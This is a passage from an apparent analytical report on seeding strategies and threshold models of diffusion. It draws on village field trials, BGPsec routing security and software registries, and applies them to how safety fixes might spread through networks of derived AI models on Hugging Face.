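Their algorithm finds a seed set whose size is at most the smallest possible size multiplied by the network's diameter (the most steps that separate any two nodes), the number of different threshold values, the logarithm of the number of nodes, and a constant. With a diameter of 8, six threshold values and 50,000 nodes, the multiplier is about 500 before the constant, so the guarantee is weak. In their experiments, though, a related method often found much better seed sets than common rules of thumb did.

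The model lacks diminishing returns, so Goldberg and Liu took a different approach and considered only seed sets that let adoption grow as a single connected group. A node then adopts once it has a neighbour in the group and the group is large enough. This restriction at most doubles the number of seeds needed. Whenever separate groups merge, one node joins them, and making every such node a seed keeps the adopters connected. There can't be more of these nodes than original seeds, since every group began with a seed.

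Few safety fixes work like secure routing. The secure routing model, like Morris's coordination game, suits a new file format better than a corrected fork, because the fork is safer regardless of what other people run.

### Whether influential nodes matter

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, questioned the idea of looking for special seeds. They simulated networks of 10,000 people with a threshold of 18 per cent, started each cascade from one person, and called the most influential tenth of people "influentials". When people had three neighbours on average, influentials had about six, but the cascades they started were barely larger than anyone else's.

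A global cascade could happen only if enough vulnerable people, those who adopt once a single neighbour has, were connected to each other. If they were, almost anyone could start one. Watts and Dodds concluded that most large cascades consist of easily influenced people influencing other easily influenced people. They compared this to a forest fire, whose size depends on wind and dry wood and hardly at all on the spark.

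Watts and Dodds did find that influentials made more difference where cascades were only just possible. In networks with far more unequal ties, where the top person influenced about 120 others, influentials started cascades more than ten times the average size when there were barely enough ties for cascades to spread. Watts and Dodds doubted that such people exist, since they knew of no study that had found someone who directly influenced over 100 others. That doubt is reasonable for consumers recommending products to friends, but popular repackagers can have far more than 100 people using their files.

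In the physicists' network, the best-connected seeds did much better than random ones. This is compatible with Watts and Dodds's result, though it seems to point the other way. Under the linear threshold model, even 30 well-chosen physicists converted fewer than 1,200 of the 10,748, so a lucky random seed had no global cascade to set off, and each seed's own ties accounted for much of its effect. Watts and Dodds mostly looked at networks where one successful start converts nearly everybody. They also tested a single seed at a time, which leaves open whether a well-chosen group could start a cascade that no individual could.

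A second challenge concerns simple contagion. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) studied the independent cascade model, in which each new adopter gets one chance to pass the behaviour to each neighbour, with a fixed probability of success. They found that, in many kinds of network, either a slightly larger set of random seeds can spread the behaviour further than the best possible set, or even the best set spreads it very little.

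In a 2018 draft, Akbarpour and colleagues explained the reason with a star, a network in which one hub has ties to many outer nodes. A hub is easy to reach at random because it has so many neighbours. If each tie works half the time, seeding the hub informs half the outer nodes. One random seed will almost certainly be an outer node, which informs the hub half the time, so it achieves about half as much. But with five random seeds, the chance that at least one informs the hub is 97 per cent, and the expected reach is 97 per cent of the best possible.

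The draft cites an estimate that surveying the social networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take over eight months. That money could pay for many extra seeds. On a model hub, parent fields already reveal part of the network for free, which weakens the case for ignoring the network. The star argument also requires that outer nodes can influence the central node. If they follow the central node but it ignores them, as a repackager might ignore the people who download its files, random seeds among the outer nodes influence no other nodes.

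Akbarpour and colleagues themselves warned that random seeding does poorly when people need several adopting neighbours. In the ring from the earlier discussion of long ties, each person watches four others and adopts once two of them have. If the ring has 1,000 people, two adjacent seeds will convert all of them. Ten random seeds will convert nobody unless two of them land within four places of each other, which has about a 31 per cent chance of happening. Twenty random seeds convert the whole ring about 80 per cent of the time, and 30 do so 98 per cent of the time.

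Everybody in the ring has the same number of ties, so the two good seeds are not influential people. They work because they are close together. For complex contagion, then, information about the network can be valuable even if hubs are not, and a planner who used it only to rank nodes by popularity would miss most of the benefit. (One field trial in Malawi, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, produced results consistent with farmers needing to learn from more than one person.)

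Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, simulated networks of 100 people with an average of seven ties each. They seeded the ten people with the most ties and gave everyone a threshold of 15 per cent. Everyone adopted when the ties were random, but adoption stalled at just over half when the same number of ties was concentrated on a few hubs. The hubs reached many people on the edge of the network who had few ties to one another and so could not reinforce each other's adoption.

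According to the regression estimates, concentrating ties increased the advantage of hubs over random seeds when thresholds were below about 12 per cent and reduced it, without necessarily reversing it, when they were higher. Above a threshold of 30 per cent, seeding ten hubs started no cascade in any of the networks.

One compromise is to seed hubs that are spread out. *Influence maximization under limited network information* used a threshold model based on shares of neighbours to test a rule that picks random nodes and seeds the best-connected neighbour of each. In networks with a few very large hubs, this rule did better than seeding the largest hubs. It also beat the simpler rule of seeding any neighbour of a random node, even when that rule had 50 per cent more seeds.

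### Reaching more nodes or reaching them sooner

The usual objective counts adopters once the spread has stopped, however long that takes. This may be good enough for free shampoo samples, but each week that a safety fix is delayed is another week in which people run the faulty weights.

Suppose one seed would lead 100 forks to adopt a fix in the second week and none after that, while another would lead 10 forks to adopt it each week for 12 weeks. The second seed scores higher on the usual objective, with 120 forks to 100. But if a planner counts the weeks each fork has the fix in place, the first seed yields 1,100 fork-weeks by the end of week 12 and the second only 780. The second does not catch up until week 28, by which time many of the forks may be obsolete.

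The simplest way for a planner to build time into the objective is to count only adoptions before a deadline. The greedy guarantee still holds for the linear threshold model, because in the lottery version a deadline only limits how many steps a follower can be from a seed.

Kempe and colleagues also considered a version in which nodes can give up the behaviour again. The planner chooses whom to approach and when, aiming to maximize the total time nodes spend as adopters within a fixed period. This is close to what matters for a safety fix, and the greedy algorithm keeps its guarantee in the linear threshold case. But this version assumes that every node draws a new random threshold at each step, so a maintainer who was nearly impossible to persuade at one step might be easy to persuade at the next.

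Random seeding slows a behaviour's spread more than it limits its reach, because the behaviour takes time to get from an outer node to a hub. In their 2018 draft, Akbarpour and colleagues proved that random seeds can match the best possible ones after any number of rounds, but may need to be several times as numerous. That multiple grows more slowly than the logarithm of the population. The proof covers simple contagion in networks where no node has an extremely large number of ties, so it doesn't apply to a network dominated by a few popular repackagers.

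## What happened when targeting was tried

In a simulation, a seed always adopts and its neighbours follow the modeller's rule. Researchers have also tried seeding with real people, mostly in villages, by training or informing a few residents and measuring what everyone else did. Network engineers and the operators of software registries, which distribute reusable packages of code, have had to decide where to start a security upgrade.

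Such an upgrade may reach many people because the seeds persuaded others, who persuaded others in turn. Only this kind of spread is evidence for a threshold model, because uptake can also rise without anyone influencing anyone else, when whoever runs the system requires the change or makes it for everyone.

### Training two farmers in each village

Beaman and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which farmers to train in pit planting, in a trial across 200 villages in Malawi. Maize farmers there usually plant on ridges or flat land, while pit planting means sowing in shallow pits that hold water. Hardly anyone used the method when the trial began. It raised yields by an estimated 44 per cent for farmers who were trained in it and took it up. Government farm advisers trained two farmers in each village, and the researchers randomly assigned 50 villages to each way of choosing them.

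In the comparison group, the advisers picked farmers as they normally would. In the other groups, the researchers simulated how knowledge would spread and picked the pair of farmers that did best. For one group, they assumed complex contagion, with farmers needing about two informed contacts on average, and usually ended up with two well-connected farmers. For another, they assumed that one contact was enough, and typically ended up with one well-connected farmer and one nearer the edge of the network. They based both simulations on a survey of whom people consulted about farming. For the last group, they assumed complex contagion again but guessed people's ties from how close together they lived.

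| How the pair was chosen | Average contacts of the two farmers | Villages with another adopter, year 2 | Villages with another adopter, year 3 | Adoption rate, year 2 | Adoption rate, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' judgement | 13 and 10 | 42% | 54% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Complex contagion | 17 and 13 | 67% | 85% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| Simple contagion | 17 and 7 | 58% | 73% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
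| Location | 9 and 6 | 53% | 73% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

These figures leave out the trained farmers, so they reflect what other people did. The figure for each simulated method is the advisers' result plus that method's estimated effect. Year 3 covers only 141 villages because one district started late.

By the third year, someone other than the seeds had adopted the method in 85 per cent of villages with complex-contagion seeds and 54 per cent of villages with seeds chosen by the advisers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Adoption rates that year were 11 per cent and 7.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Targeting therefore helped the method get started in more villages, but it is unclear from the trial how much it raised eventual use.

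The trial is also weaker evidence for complex contagion than the table might suggest. The gap between complex-contagion and simple-contagion villages could be due to chance in both years. The results from villages with seeds chosen by location are harder still to explain. Their seeds had fewer contacts than the farmers the advisers picked, so these villages should have done worse if being well connected were all that mattered, yet more of these villages had another adopter by year 3.

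Better evidence comes from individual farmers. The researchers knew which farmers each simulation would have picked in every village, even where those farmers were not trained, so they could compare people whose contacts happened to be trained with people in similar network positions whose contacts were not. In the first year, 22 per cent of people who knew neither trained farmer had heard of pit planting. People who knew both were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of it, while knowing only one made almost no difference. A threshold of two would produce this pattern.

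The pattern is weaker for adoption. In the second year, knowing both farmers raised adoption by 3.9 percentage points and knowing one raised it by 1.2. The difference between these effects could be due to chance, and it had mostly disappeared by the third year. Hearing about a method and using it may have different thresholds.

Only 30 per cent of the farmers trained as seeds used pits in the first year, although doing so earned them a gift worth $8. In the researchers' model, trained farmers could inform others without adopting pits themselves. Similarly, a developer who briefs five repackagers about a safety fix might find that only one or two publish corrected files. A simulation that counts all five as adopters would then overstate the fix's spread.

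### Cheaper ways to find the seeds

Mapping everyone's contacts is expensive, and Beaman and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues tried asking villagers who was good at spreading news.

Their first trial took place in 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. The researchers told three or five households in each village about a promotion in which anyone who made a free phone call would win cash or a mobile phone. In a third of the villages they told random households, and these villages produced 8.1 calls on average. In another third they told respected elders, and the average was 6.9. In the rest they told people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news, and the average was 11.7.

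The advantage of the named people over random households could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Calls varied widely between villages, and half the villages produced three or fewer. Because random selection sometimes picked a named person, the researchers also compared villages where they had told at least one named person with villages where they had told none, regardless of assigned group. After adjusting for the number of named people in each village, the villages where at least one was told produced 3.8 more calls, a statistically significant difference.

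In one village, a seed put up posters and 106 calls came in. The researchers left this village out of the main analysis because they wanted to study word of mouth, but the result is relevant to anyone who mainly wants a message to reach people. A model hub can do something equivalent without choosing any seeds, for example by putting a notice on the page of every affected model.

In the second trial, researchers asked six people in each of 521 villages in Haryana to pass on information about monthly vaccination camps. About 18 per cent refused and were not replaced, and the rest received a reminder by text and phone call every month. Where the researchers had chosen households at random, an average of 18.1 children came to each camp. Where they had chosen people known for spreading news, 4.9 more came (p = 0.05), an increase of 27 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives 22 per cent. Choosing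 people whom villagers trusted, or who were both trusted and good at spreading news, had smaller effects that were not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the 4.9-child increase.

In a test of text reminders in some of these villages, either a third or two-thirds of the families who had already been to a camp received a text about their child's next vaccine. Neither version detectably raised attendance. Banerjee and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that enough random seeds can replace well-chosen ones, and as a sign of complex contagion. That seems too strong, because many of these families may have planned to return anyway, and an automated text is a poor substitute for a neighbour's advice. The result still suggests that texting many people can achieve less than having a few people start conversations.

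Another shortcut is to pick people at random, ask each to name friends, and seed one of those friends. On average, the friends have more contacts than the people who named them. *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) tested this method in 176 Honduran villages with 24,702 participants. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to teach them about the health of mothers and young children. The villages differed in the share of households selected, from none to all, and in whether the researchers selected households at random or selected the households of friends named by randomly chosen people.

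The researchers tracked 117 measures of what people knew, believed and did. Seeding friends did better than random seeding on 34 of them. On those 34, it needed 7.4 per cent fewer households on average to achieve the same result. When the analysis counted only households that received at least 15 visits, seeding friends did better on 93 measures, but the average reduction fell to 2.9 per cent.

Those totals include the households that the health workers visited. Only the unvisited households show whether anything spread, and for them the saving was about 1.5 per cent across 113 measures. Airoldi and Christakis report larger gains where only a small share of households took part, so a planner with few seeds might do better than the average. The trial also found effects on friends of friends, which is direct evidence of spread from person to person, but choosing better seeds usually increased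 that spread only a little.

Friends had a greater advantage over random seeds on measures that were easier to change. The correlation was weak across all 117 measures (0.20) and moderate among the 44 that concerned practices (0.44). This need not contradict the theory that choosing seeds well matters most for complex contagion, because friends of random people are scattered around a village and often lack the shared contacts that reinforcement requires. The Honduran method may therefore work better for a safety fix that a maintainer can install in five minutes than for one that requires retraining.

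A planner could also seed the people with the most ties. Hsiao and Christakis reanalysed an earlier Honduran trial that did this and offered villagers tickets for either chlorine to purify water or multivitamins. Among the nine villages offered chlorine, fewer people redeemed their tickets where ties were concentrated on a few residents. The nine villages offered multivitamins showed little or no such pattern. This fits their argument that hubs are poor seeds when people need reinforcement, but nine villages is a very small sample. They also inferred that chlorine had a higher threshold from its lower uptake, but people may have refused it for other reasons, such as the taste.

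### Upgrading the Internet's routing

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that use a protocol called BGP to announce to one another which destinations they can reach. BGP does not verify these announcements, so a network can capture traffic by falsely announcing a short route to someone else's address. In BGPsec, a secure version of the protocol, each network signs the announcements it passes on. BGPsec can verify a route only if every network along it has upgraded, so the first networks to pay for the upgrade gain very little.

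Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, proposed starting a cascade by having upgraded networks prefer secure routes whenever two routes were otherwise equally good. A carrier could then attract paying traffic by upgrading, and its rivals would have a reason to follow. In their simulations, a carrier upgraded once it expected its paying traffic to rise by more than a threshold percentage. With a threshold of 5 per cent and ten seeds (five large content companies and five of the biggest carriers), 85 per cent of networks ended up secure. Higher thresholds made the cascade smaller and the choice of seeds more important.

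Much of that 85 per cent received the upgrade by default from their carriers, and the cascade consisted of carriers influencing each other. Most networks are small customers that carry nobody else's traffic, and in the simulation each carrier that upgraded also installed a simplified version for its customers of this kind.

The prediction also relied on the standard assumption that carriers prefer routes through paying customers to routes through peers, networks with which they exchange traffic for free. Bush (2011), an Internet engineer, objected in a mailing-list exchange titled *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* that several of the largest carriers had done the opposite for decades. Goldberg (2011) replied that the paper was about how to deploy secure routing step by step, given the goal of getting as many networks as possible to adopt it, and that this requires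 some account of why a network would bother. The reply is reasonable, but the 85 per cent figure still depends on assumptions that may be wrong for some of the carriers chosen as seeds.

Nobody had good data on the real thresholds either. Goldberg and Liu noted that network operators keep this kind of business information private and that many are in countries that might not cooperate with a survey. Studies of such upgrades had instead assumed thresholds between 5 and 50 per cent.

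In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) studied how much safety BGPsec, a security upgrade for internet routing, would provide if only some networks adopted it. Using a map of 39,056 networks, they simulated attacks in which one network falsely claimed to be directly connected to another, and measured the share of networks that kept using a legitimate route. Before any network adopted BGPsec, an easier measure that checks only who owns an address kept at least 60 per cent of networks on legitimate routes, on average.

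The further gain from BGPsec depended on how upgraded networks ranked security against cost and route length. In a survey of 100 network operators, 41 per cent said they would put security third and 10 per cent said they would put it first. The others would put it second or did not answer. If every upgraded network put security third, the share on legitimate routes could not exceed 75 per cent whichever networks upgraded, so no choice of seeds could add more than 15 percentage points.

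An upgraded network still has to accept old-style announcements, or it would lose contact with every network that has not upgraded. In one example, a web-hosting company has a paid, secure route to the large carrier Level 3. An attacker uses the old protocol to claim a direct connection to Level 3, and the claim reaches the company through a peer. The company prefers free routes to paid ones, so it abandons the secure route and sends its traffic to the attacker.

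Such attacks made deployment at the largest carriers almost useless. Most other networks pay to reach these carriers, so a false route that costs nothing looks attractive. When an attacker impersonated a connection to one of them and networks ranked security third, about 80 per cent of networks would choose the false route regardless of who had upgraded. Lychev and colleagues recommended starting with the next tier down, the 100 networks with the most customers among those that buy service from a larger carrier. This reversed the earlier advice to start at the top, although two of the three researchers had also written the 2011 paper.

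The seeds that most increase uptake may therefore do little to improve safety. A similar problem could arise with AI models if a popular repackager published a corrected file next to a smaller, faster uncorrected one. The repackager would count as an adopter even though many users kept downloading the uncorrected file.

No one tested the proposed cascade on the real Internet. Birge-Lee, Wanner and colleagues (2022), in *Creating a Secure Underlay for the Internet*, reported that BGPsec had yet to see production deployment, more than a decade after the simulations. They attributed this to technical problems, such as slow verification and poor scaling. They also described a wider obstacle to secure routing, that a network must invest heavily while gaining little in the early stages. Seeding was meant to solve this problem. Since no group of large carriers went first, the failure is little evidence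 of what would have happened if one had. It does show that identifying promising seeds on a network map is much easier than getting them to adopt.

### Software registries

Registries have more power over their users than anyone has over the Internet's networks. The two best known are npm, which distributes JavaScript packages and belongs to GitHub, and PyPI, which distributes Python packages. Programmers build packages on top of other packages, so a change to one can reach thousands of others.

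*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) measured this reach on npm. Installing an average package meant trusting code from 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. An attacker who took over the accounts of 20 of the most influential maintainers could have reached more than half of all npm packages.

These figures measure how far code can spread, not how maintainers influence one another. A package manager can deliver a new version to a project whose developers have never heard of the package's author. Derived AI models have no such tool, so a repackager with thousands of dependent models would not have the same reach as an npm maintainer with thousands of dependent packages.

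*Heard It through the Gitvine* (Lamba, Trockman and colleagues, 2020) examined whether maintainers also copy each other's habits. It traced the spread of automated tools, such as those that test code or check its style, across npm projects. Many projects display a badge on their front page for each tool they use, and the project's history records when the badge appeared. The study found that exposure to other users of a tool, competition between tools and the visibility of a tool's use all significantly affected whether projects adopted it.

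Of these cases, this one is closest to maintainers watching one another, and adoption was voluntary. But exposure was not assigned at random. Developers who work together often have similar needs and read the same websites, so they may adopt the same tool at about the same time without influencing each other. Badges also make the adoption of a tool far easier to see than the re-basing of a model.

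To secure accounts, the registries made two-factor login compulsory for maintainers of their most used packages. Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a hardware key, in addition to a password. GitHub started in February 2022 with maintainers of the 100 npm packages that had the most dependents (other packages that rely on them). It extended the rule to the top 500 that May, and in November to every package with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents. PyPI announced a similar rule in July 2022 for the most downloaded 1 per cent of its projects, about 3,500 of them, and offered their maintainers free hardware keys.

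Targeting the most popular packages in this way quickly protected a large share of downloads, but it also met some resistance. One Python developer deleted his package, atomicwrites, and uploaded it again to lose its "critical" label, which removed old versions that other projects still used. A model hub that imposed duties only on its most popular accounts would give their owners a similar reason to leave or start over.

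There is little sign that the first maintainers to comply led others to adopt two-factor login. In May 2022, three months after the rule for the top 100 packages took effect, GitHub reported that only 6.44 per cent of npm users had it. Without a figure from before the rule, some imitation remains possible, but a share this low rules out a large cascade by then. PyPI did not rely on a cascade either, and announced in 2023 that everyone who maintained a project would need two-factor login by the end of the year.

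## The network of derived models and how it changes

Part of the network of derived models is already public, whereas the researchers in Malawi had to ask whole villages whom they consulted about farming before choosing which farmers to train. Each parent field that an uploader fills in on Hugging Face gives one derivation link, from a parent to a child, and three research groups have collected these links in bulk. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot of 1.82 million from June 2025, and *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses one of 2.56 million from February 2026.

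### A few huge families and many tiny ones

About 69 per cent of the models in Chen and colleagues' snapshot have no recorded parent or child. The other 566,000 account for 88 per cent of downloads. They form about 25,000 families, each consisting of a root (a model with no recorded parent) and all its descendants. Four in five families have five or fewer members, and only 117 have more than 1,000.

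The ten parents with the most children have about 162,000 between them, roughly 30 per cent of all derived models. Wei and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Their fitted curve implies that for every model with at least 1,000 children, only about eight have at least 100.

The table shows eight of the largest families in Chen and colleagues' data.

| Root model | Direct children, June 2025 | Family size, March 2025 | Family size, July 2025 | Change |
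|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 32,497 | 32,535 | 32,560 | +25 |
| FLUX.1-dev (images) | 32,173 | 22,725 | 32,796 | +10,071 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 30,580 | 30,653 | 30,621 | −32 |
| gemma-2b | 23,792 | 23,896 | 23,885 | −11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | under 4,000 | 10,919 | 13,875 | +2,956 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | under 4,000 | 10,288 | 11,221 | +933 |
| gemma-7b | 9,569 | 9,754 | 9,871 | +117 |
| distilbert-base-uncased | 9,205 | 8,285 | 9,573 | +1,288 |

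In the four biggest families, nearly every model is a direct child of the root, so each family is almost a pure star. The Llama and Mistral families have more layers. Llama-3.1-8B has fewer than 4,000 children in a family of nearly 14,000, so most of its descendants are at least two steps away. A fix to the root would have to pass through somebody else's model to reach them.

Chen and colleagues report that the average chain from a root to a model with no children is six steps long and the longest is 40. The average is a poor guide to the typical model because merges multiply the number of chains that end at a model. If each generation has two models, both merged from the two before them, the number of chains ending at a given model doubles every generation and passes 1,000 after ten. Merges make up 2 per cent of derived models in the snapshot but are the most common type of step in nearly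 half of the chains.

Among 191,072 fine-tunes in Laufer and colleagues' data, about 79 per cent are direct children of a root, 16 per cent are grandchildren, and 6 per cent are further down. One family they describe, from IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. Its root has 18 children, only two of which have children of their own.

Few derived models have more than one parent. The network that Wei and colleagues built has about 653,000 derived models and 683,000 links, or 1.05 parents per derived model. If the links beyond one per model all belong to the 14,455 merges, a merge has about three parents on average. The most parents of any model in Chen and colleagues' data is 65. Only 29,286 of the derived models in Wei and colleagues' network, about 4 per cent, have children.

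Merges join families that would otherwise be separate. If we ignore the direction of the links, 44 per cent of the models in Wei and colleagues' network form one connected piece, with roots as different as Google's BERT and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. Laufer and colleagues suggest that nearly all models could end up in one such piece as merging becomes more popular. This wouldn't help a fix spread from one family to another, because it would have to go up from a merged model to its other parent, and weights pass only from parent to child.

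### Parents that nobody declared

These maps depend on what uploaders chose to write. Chen and colleagues sampled 378 text models from the most downloaded tenth and checked them by hand. They found that 251 were derived from another model, and that the uploaders of 79 of these, nearly a third, named no parent. When uploaders did name a parent, they were almost always right.

Some omissions look like oversights. The card for Google's gemma-2b-it, a version of gemma-2b trained to follow instructions, does not name gemma-2b. In other cases the hub offers no suitable category, for example when somebody has only converted a model to a different file format.

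One missing link also hides every model below it. If uploaders declare 68.5 per cent of links, as in this sample, and the missing links are random, a developer can trace 47 per cent of grandchildren and 32 per cent of great-grandchildren. The figures could be higher for hobbyists' adapters, since training software often fills in the parent automatically. Wei and colleagues recovered some missing links by reading adapters' configuration files, which can list the parent even when the model card does not.

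The weights also contain evidence of which model was derived from which. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares two related models with a third from the same family. The weight changes that lead from a parent to two separately trained children point in nearly unrelated directions. The changes that lead from one child to the parent and to the other child point in more similar directions, because both involve undoing the first child's training. The method therefore picks as the parent whichever of the two models has less overlap between its directions to the other model and to the third. It was right for 95.3 per cent of parent–child pairs in a test on 176 language models.

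This method could help a developer find unlisted forks, but it needs a separate test to establish that the models are related. Its accuracy was also measured against declared parents, so it is less certain for undocumented forks.

### Bulk uploads in the largest families

Qwen1.5-0.5B has more children than any other model, which is odd for a very small, old model. Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam, some of which got past the filter they used to remove models with very few downloads.

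Individual pages show what automated uploads look like. One account published both *qwen-7b-flock-1719238275* and *qwen-7b-flock-1719198637*, whose names end in computer timestamps 11 hours apart on 24 June 2024. An adapter called *Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1722993978* appeared on Hugging Face that August, and Protect AI's security scan *ufaooo / Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1724297727* (2024) lists another from a different account with a name in the same format. A fourth account on Hugging Face held 562 models, many named by task number. Automated uploads continue in newer families, such as a Qwen3 model on Hugging Face whose name ends in "Gensyn-Swarm-regal_rough_salamander".

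A few examples aren't enough to estimate how many of the 32,497 children came from scripts. There seems to be no published count, but the table gives indirect evidence. Three of the four largest families hardly changed in size between March and July 2025, although people were adding about 7,400 derived models to the hub every week. Age doesn't fully explain this, since Mistral-7B-v0.1 is older and still gained 933 descendants. A burst of automated uploads that later stopped would produce this pattern.

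Those three roots have nearly 87,000 children, 16 per cent of all derived models in the snapshot. If many of these children are leftovers from automated runs, uptake among derived models is a badly distorted measure, because thousands of abandoned repositories could make a successful fix look like a failure.

Copies also inflate counts of popular models. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) started with 6,638 repositories that had at least 5,000 downloads and removed 1,411 of them, about a fifth, as mirrors or duplicates. It also mentions an Nvidia model whose published carbon emissions were implausibly high. Unsloth's mirror still had the earlier version of the document, so even a correction to a document can fail to reach the copies.

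### What threshold models predict along family lines

Suppose each maintainer watches only the models she built on, and adopts a fix once a large enough share of them have it. If she built on only one parent model, that share is either zero or 100 per cent, so once the parent has the fix, her threshold is met, whatever it is. She adopts the fix, then the maintainers who built on her model do the same, and a fix to the root eventually reaches every model in the tree.

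This prediction does not depend on the thresholds, so measuring them would not improve it. It is also false, since many forks stay on old weights. A share-of-neighbours rule is useful only when a model has several neighbours, and derivation links rarely provide that many.

A more realistic rule is that each child copies its parent's fix with some fixed probability, say 0.1. Suppose a root model has 20 children, each with five children of its own. On average, 2 of the 20 children adopt the fix. A grandchild can adopt it only if its parent has, so its chance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and on average one of the 100 grandchildren adopts it. The fix therefore reaches an average of 3 of the 120 derived models.

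Under the same rule, if every root published a fix and each child copied its parent with probability 0.1, about 8 per cent of the fine-tunes that Laufer and colleagues counted would adopt. About 98 per cent of those adopters would be direct children of a root, so the fixes would spread almost entirely by broadcast rather than cascade. Raising the probability to 0.5 would increase uptake to about 44 per cent, and direct children would still make up nine in ten adopters.

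Seeding a derived model would achieve even less. About 96 per cent of derived models have no children, so a seed chosen at random among them would almost always convert no other model.

Merges are the exception, because their maintainers have several parents to watch. A maintainer with three parents and a threshold of one half would wait until two of them had adopted the fix. But re-merging with only some parents corrected may not remove a proportional share of the flaw. Chen and colleagues tested merged models for three kinds of risk, including how often attackers could get round a model's refusals. The merged models tended to resemble their best or worst parent and were seldom close to the average.

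### Where peer influence could travel

If maintainers influence one another, they probably do so through ties that the family tree doesn't show. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent have more similar metadata than either has to the parent. Shared tools are a likelier explanation for this than siblings copying each other. About 30 per cent of derived models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", and the pattern appears only among fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that it comes from the software people use to make them.

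A shared tool can spread a fix without any threshold. If the developers of a training program changed its default parent model to the corrected version, everyone who kept the default would build later models on that version. Peers would influence only the maintainers' choice of tool, as with the npm projects that displayed badges for the tools they used.

Registries work in a similar way. A company's IT department decides which models its staff can load, and whoever runs a public library for a program such as Ollama decides which file a user gets by default. Registry operators could also watch one another, and a cautious one might wait until two others had accepted a corrected file. There are far fewer operators than maintainers, so even a few following each other's decisions could affect many users.

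Forums come closest to the situation that threshold models describe. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, studied discussions on Hugging Face and noted that much of the conversation about open models happens elsewhere, on Discord (a group-chat service) and Reddit. A forum resembles Granovetter's town square more than Watts's sparse network. In a forum with 500 active members, someone who waits for 2 per cent of them to update first needs to see ten reports of success, since updates that nobody posts about don't count. The fix could therefore stall unless a few people have thresholds at or near zero.

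Maintainers can watch their rivals on leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. Lambert and Brand observe that users of open models tend to choose the best one available, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. A fix that lowers a model's score is therefore less likely to spread. Each maintainer who adopted it would slip down the ranking, which could deter the others. A leaderboard that also scored safety might reverse this incentive.

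Repackagers could connect model families that share no derivation links, because each repackager handles many families. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a growing layer of such intermediaries, based on download data that count each user once a day. Lmstudio-community, an account that repackages models for a desktop program, received 16.4 per cent of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6 per cent for Qwen's.

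Nobody appears to have mapped these ties among the maintainers of derived models. Without a map, a planner can't check the cascade condition or run the greedy algorithm on the maintainers' network, and the derivation links are a poor substitute.

### Ties that do not last

Even a good map of the network would soon be out of date. Over 17 weekly snapshots in the spring of 2025, Chen and colleagues recorded an average of 27,311 new models and 6,190 deletions a week. Derived models accounted for 7,432 of the additions and 1,771 of the deletions. If this continued for a year, between 35 and 46 per cent of the derived models at the end would have been added during that year.

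About 127 of the models deleted each week had children, and removing them cut 528 descendants a week off from their recorded ancestry. An orphaned model with a full set of weights still runs, but its maintainer has lost the page where a fix might have appeared. An orphaned adapter cannot run without a copy of the parent. A model's name can also mislead after the model is deleted or transferred, because some catalogues and programs still fetch it by name, as Unit 42, a security research group, has warned.

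The ranking of the largest families also changes. FLUX.1-dev, an image model, went from fourth to first in less than four months, and Qwen2.5-7B entered the top ten at seventh. The shifts are bigger over longer periods. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024, then fell to 11 per cent. The spam problem affects the timing of Qwen's rise, but it can hardly explain a lead that persisted into 2026. A seeding plan based on the Llama community of 2024 would have missed most of the people making new models two years later.

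People's attention shifts even faster. Choksi and colleagues examined comments and proposed changes on 1.1 million models. Only 8.5 per cent of the models had any, and those averaged two participants. Activity on a model lasted about six weeks on average and peaked sharply after release. Bigger communities declined more steeply, the opposite of what usually happens in open-source software.

Some participants remained interested. Choksi and colleagues followed models tagged for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on Apple chips, and saw each burst of discussion fade and another begin around the next release. They found similar patterns for image generation, finance and role-play. They call these communities nomadic, and compare the pattern to an open-source project splitting and relocating every 50 days.

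Comments measure only visible attention. A maintainer may read about a model for months without posting, and a company may run it for years. Still, a developer who announces a fix on the model's discussion page three months after release will probably reach few people. The same announcement might reach more people on the newest model's page, or in a Discord group that outlasts any single release.

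### What changes in the theory when ties move

In a temporal network, ties exist only at certain times, so the order of contacts matters. Suppose maintainer A discusses models with B in the first week, and B discusses them with C in the third. A fix that starts with A can reach C, but one that starts with C cannot reach A unless A and B talk again. A map that combines a month of contacts leaves out their order, so A and C would look like equally good seeds.

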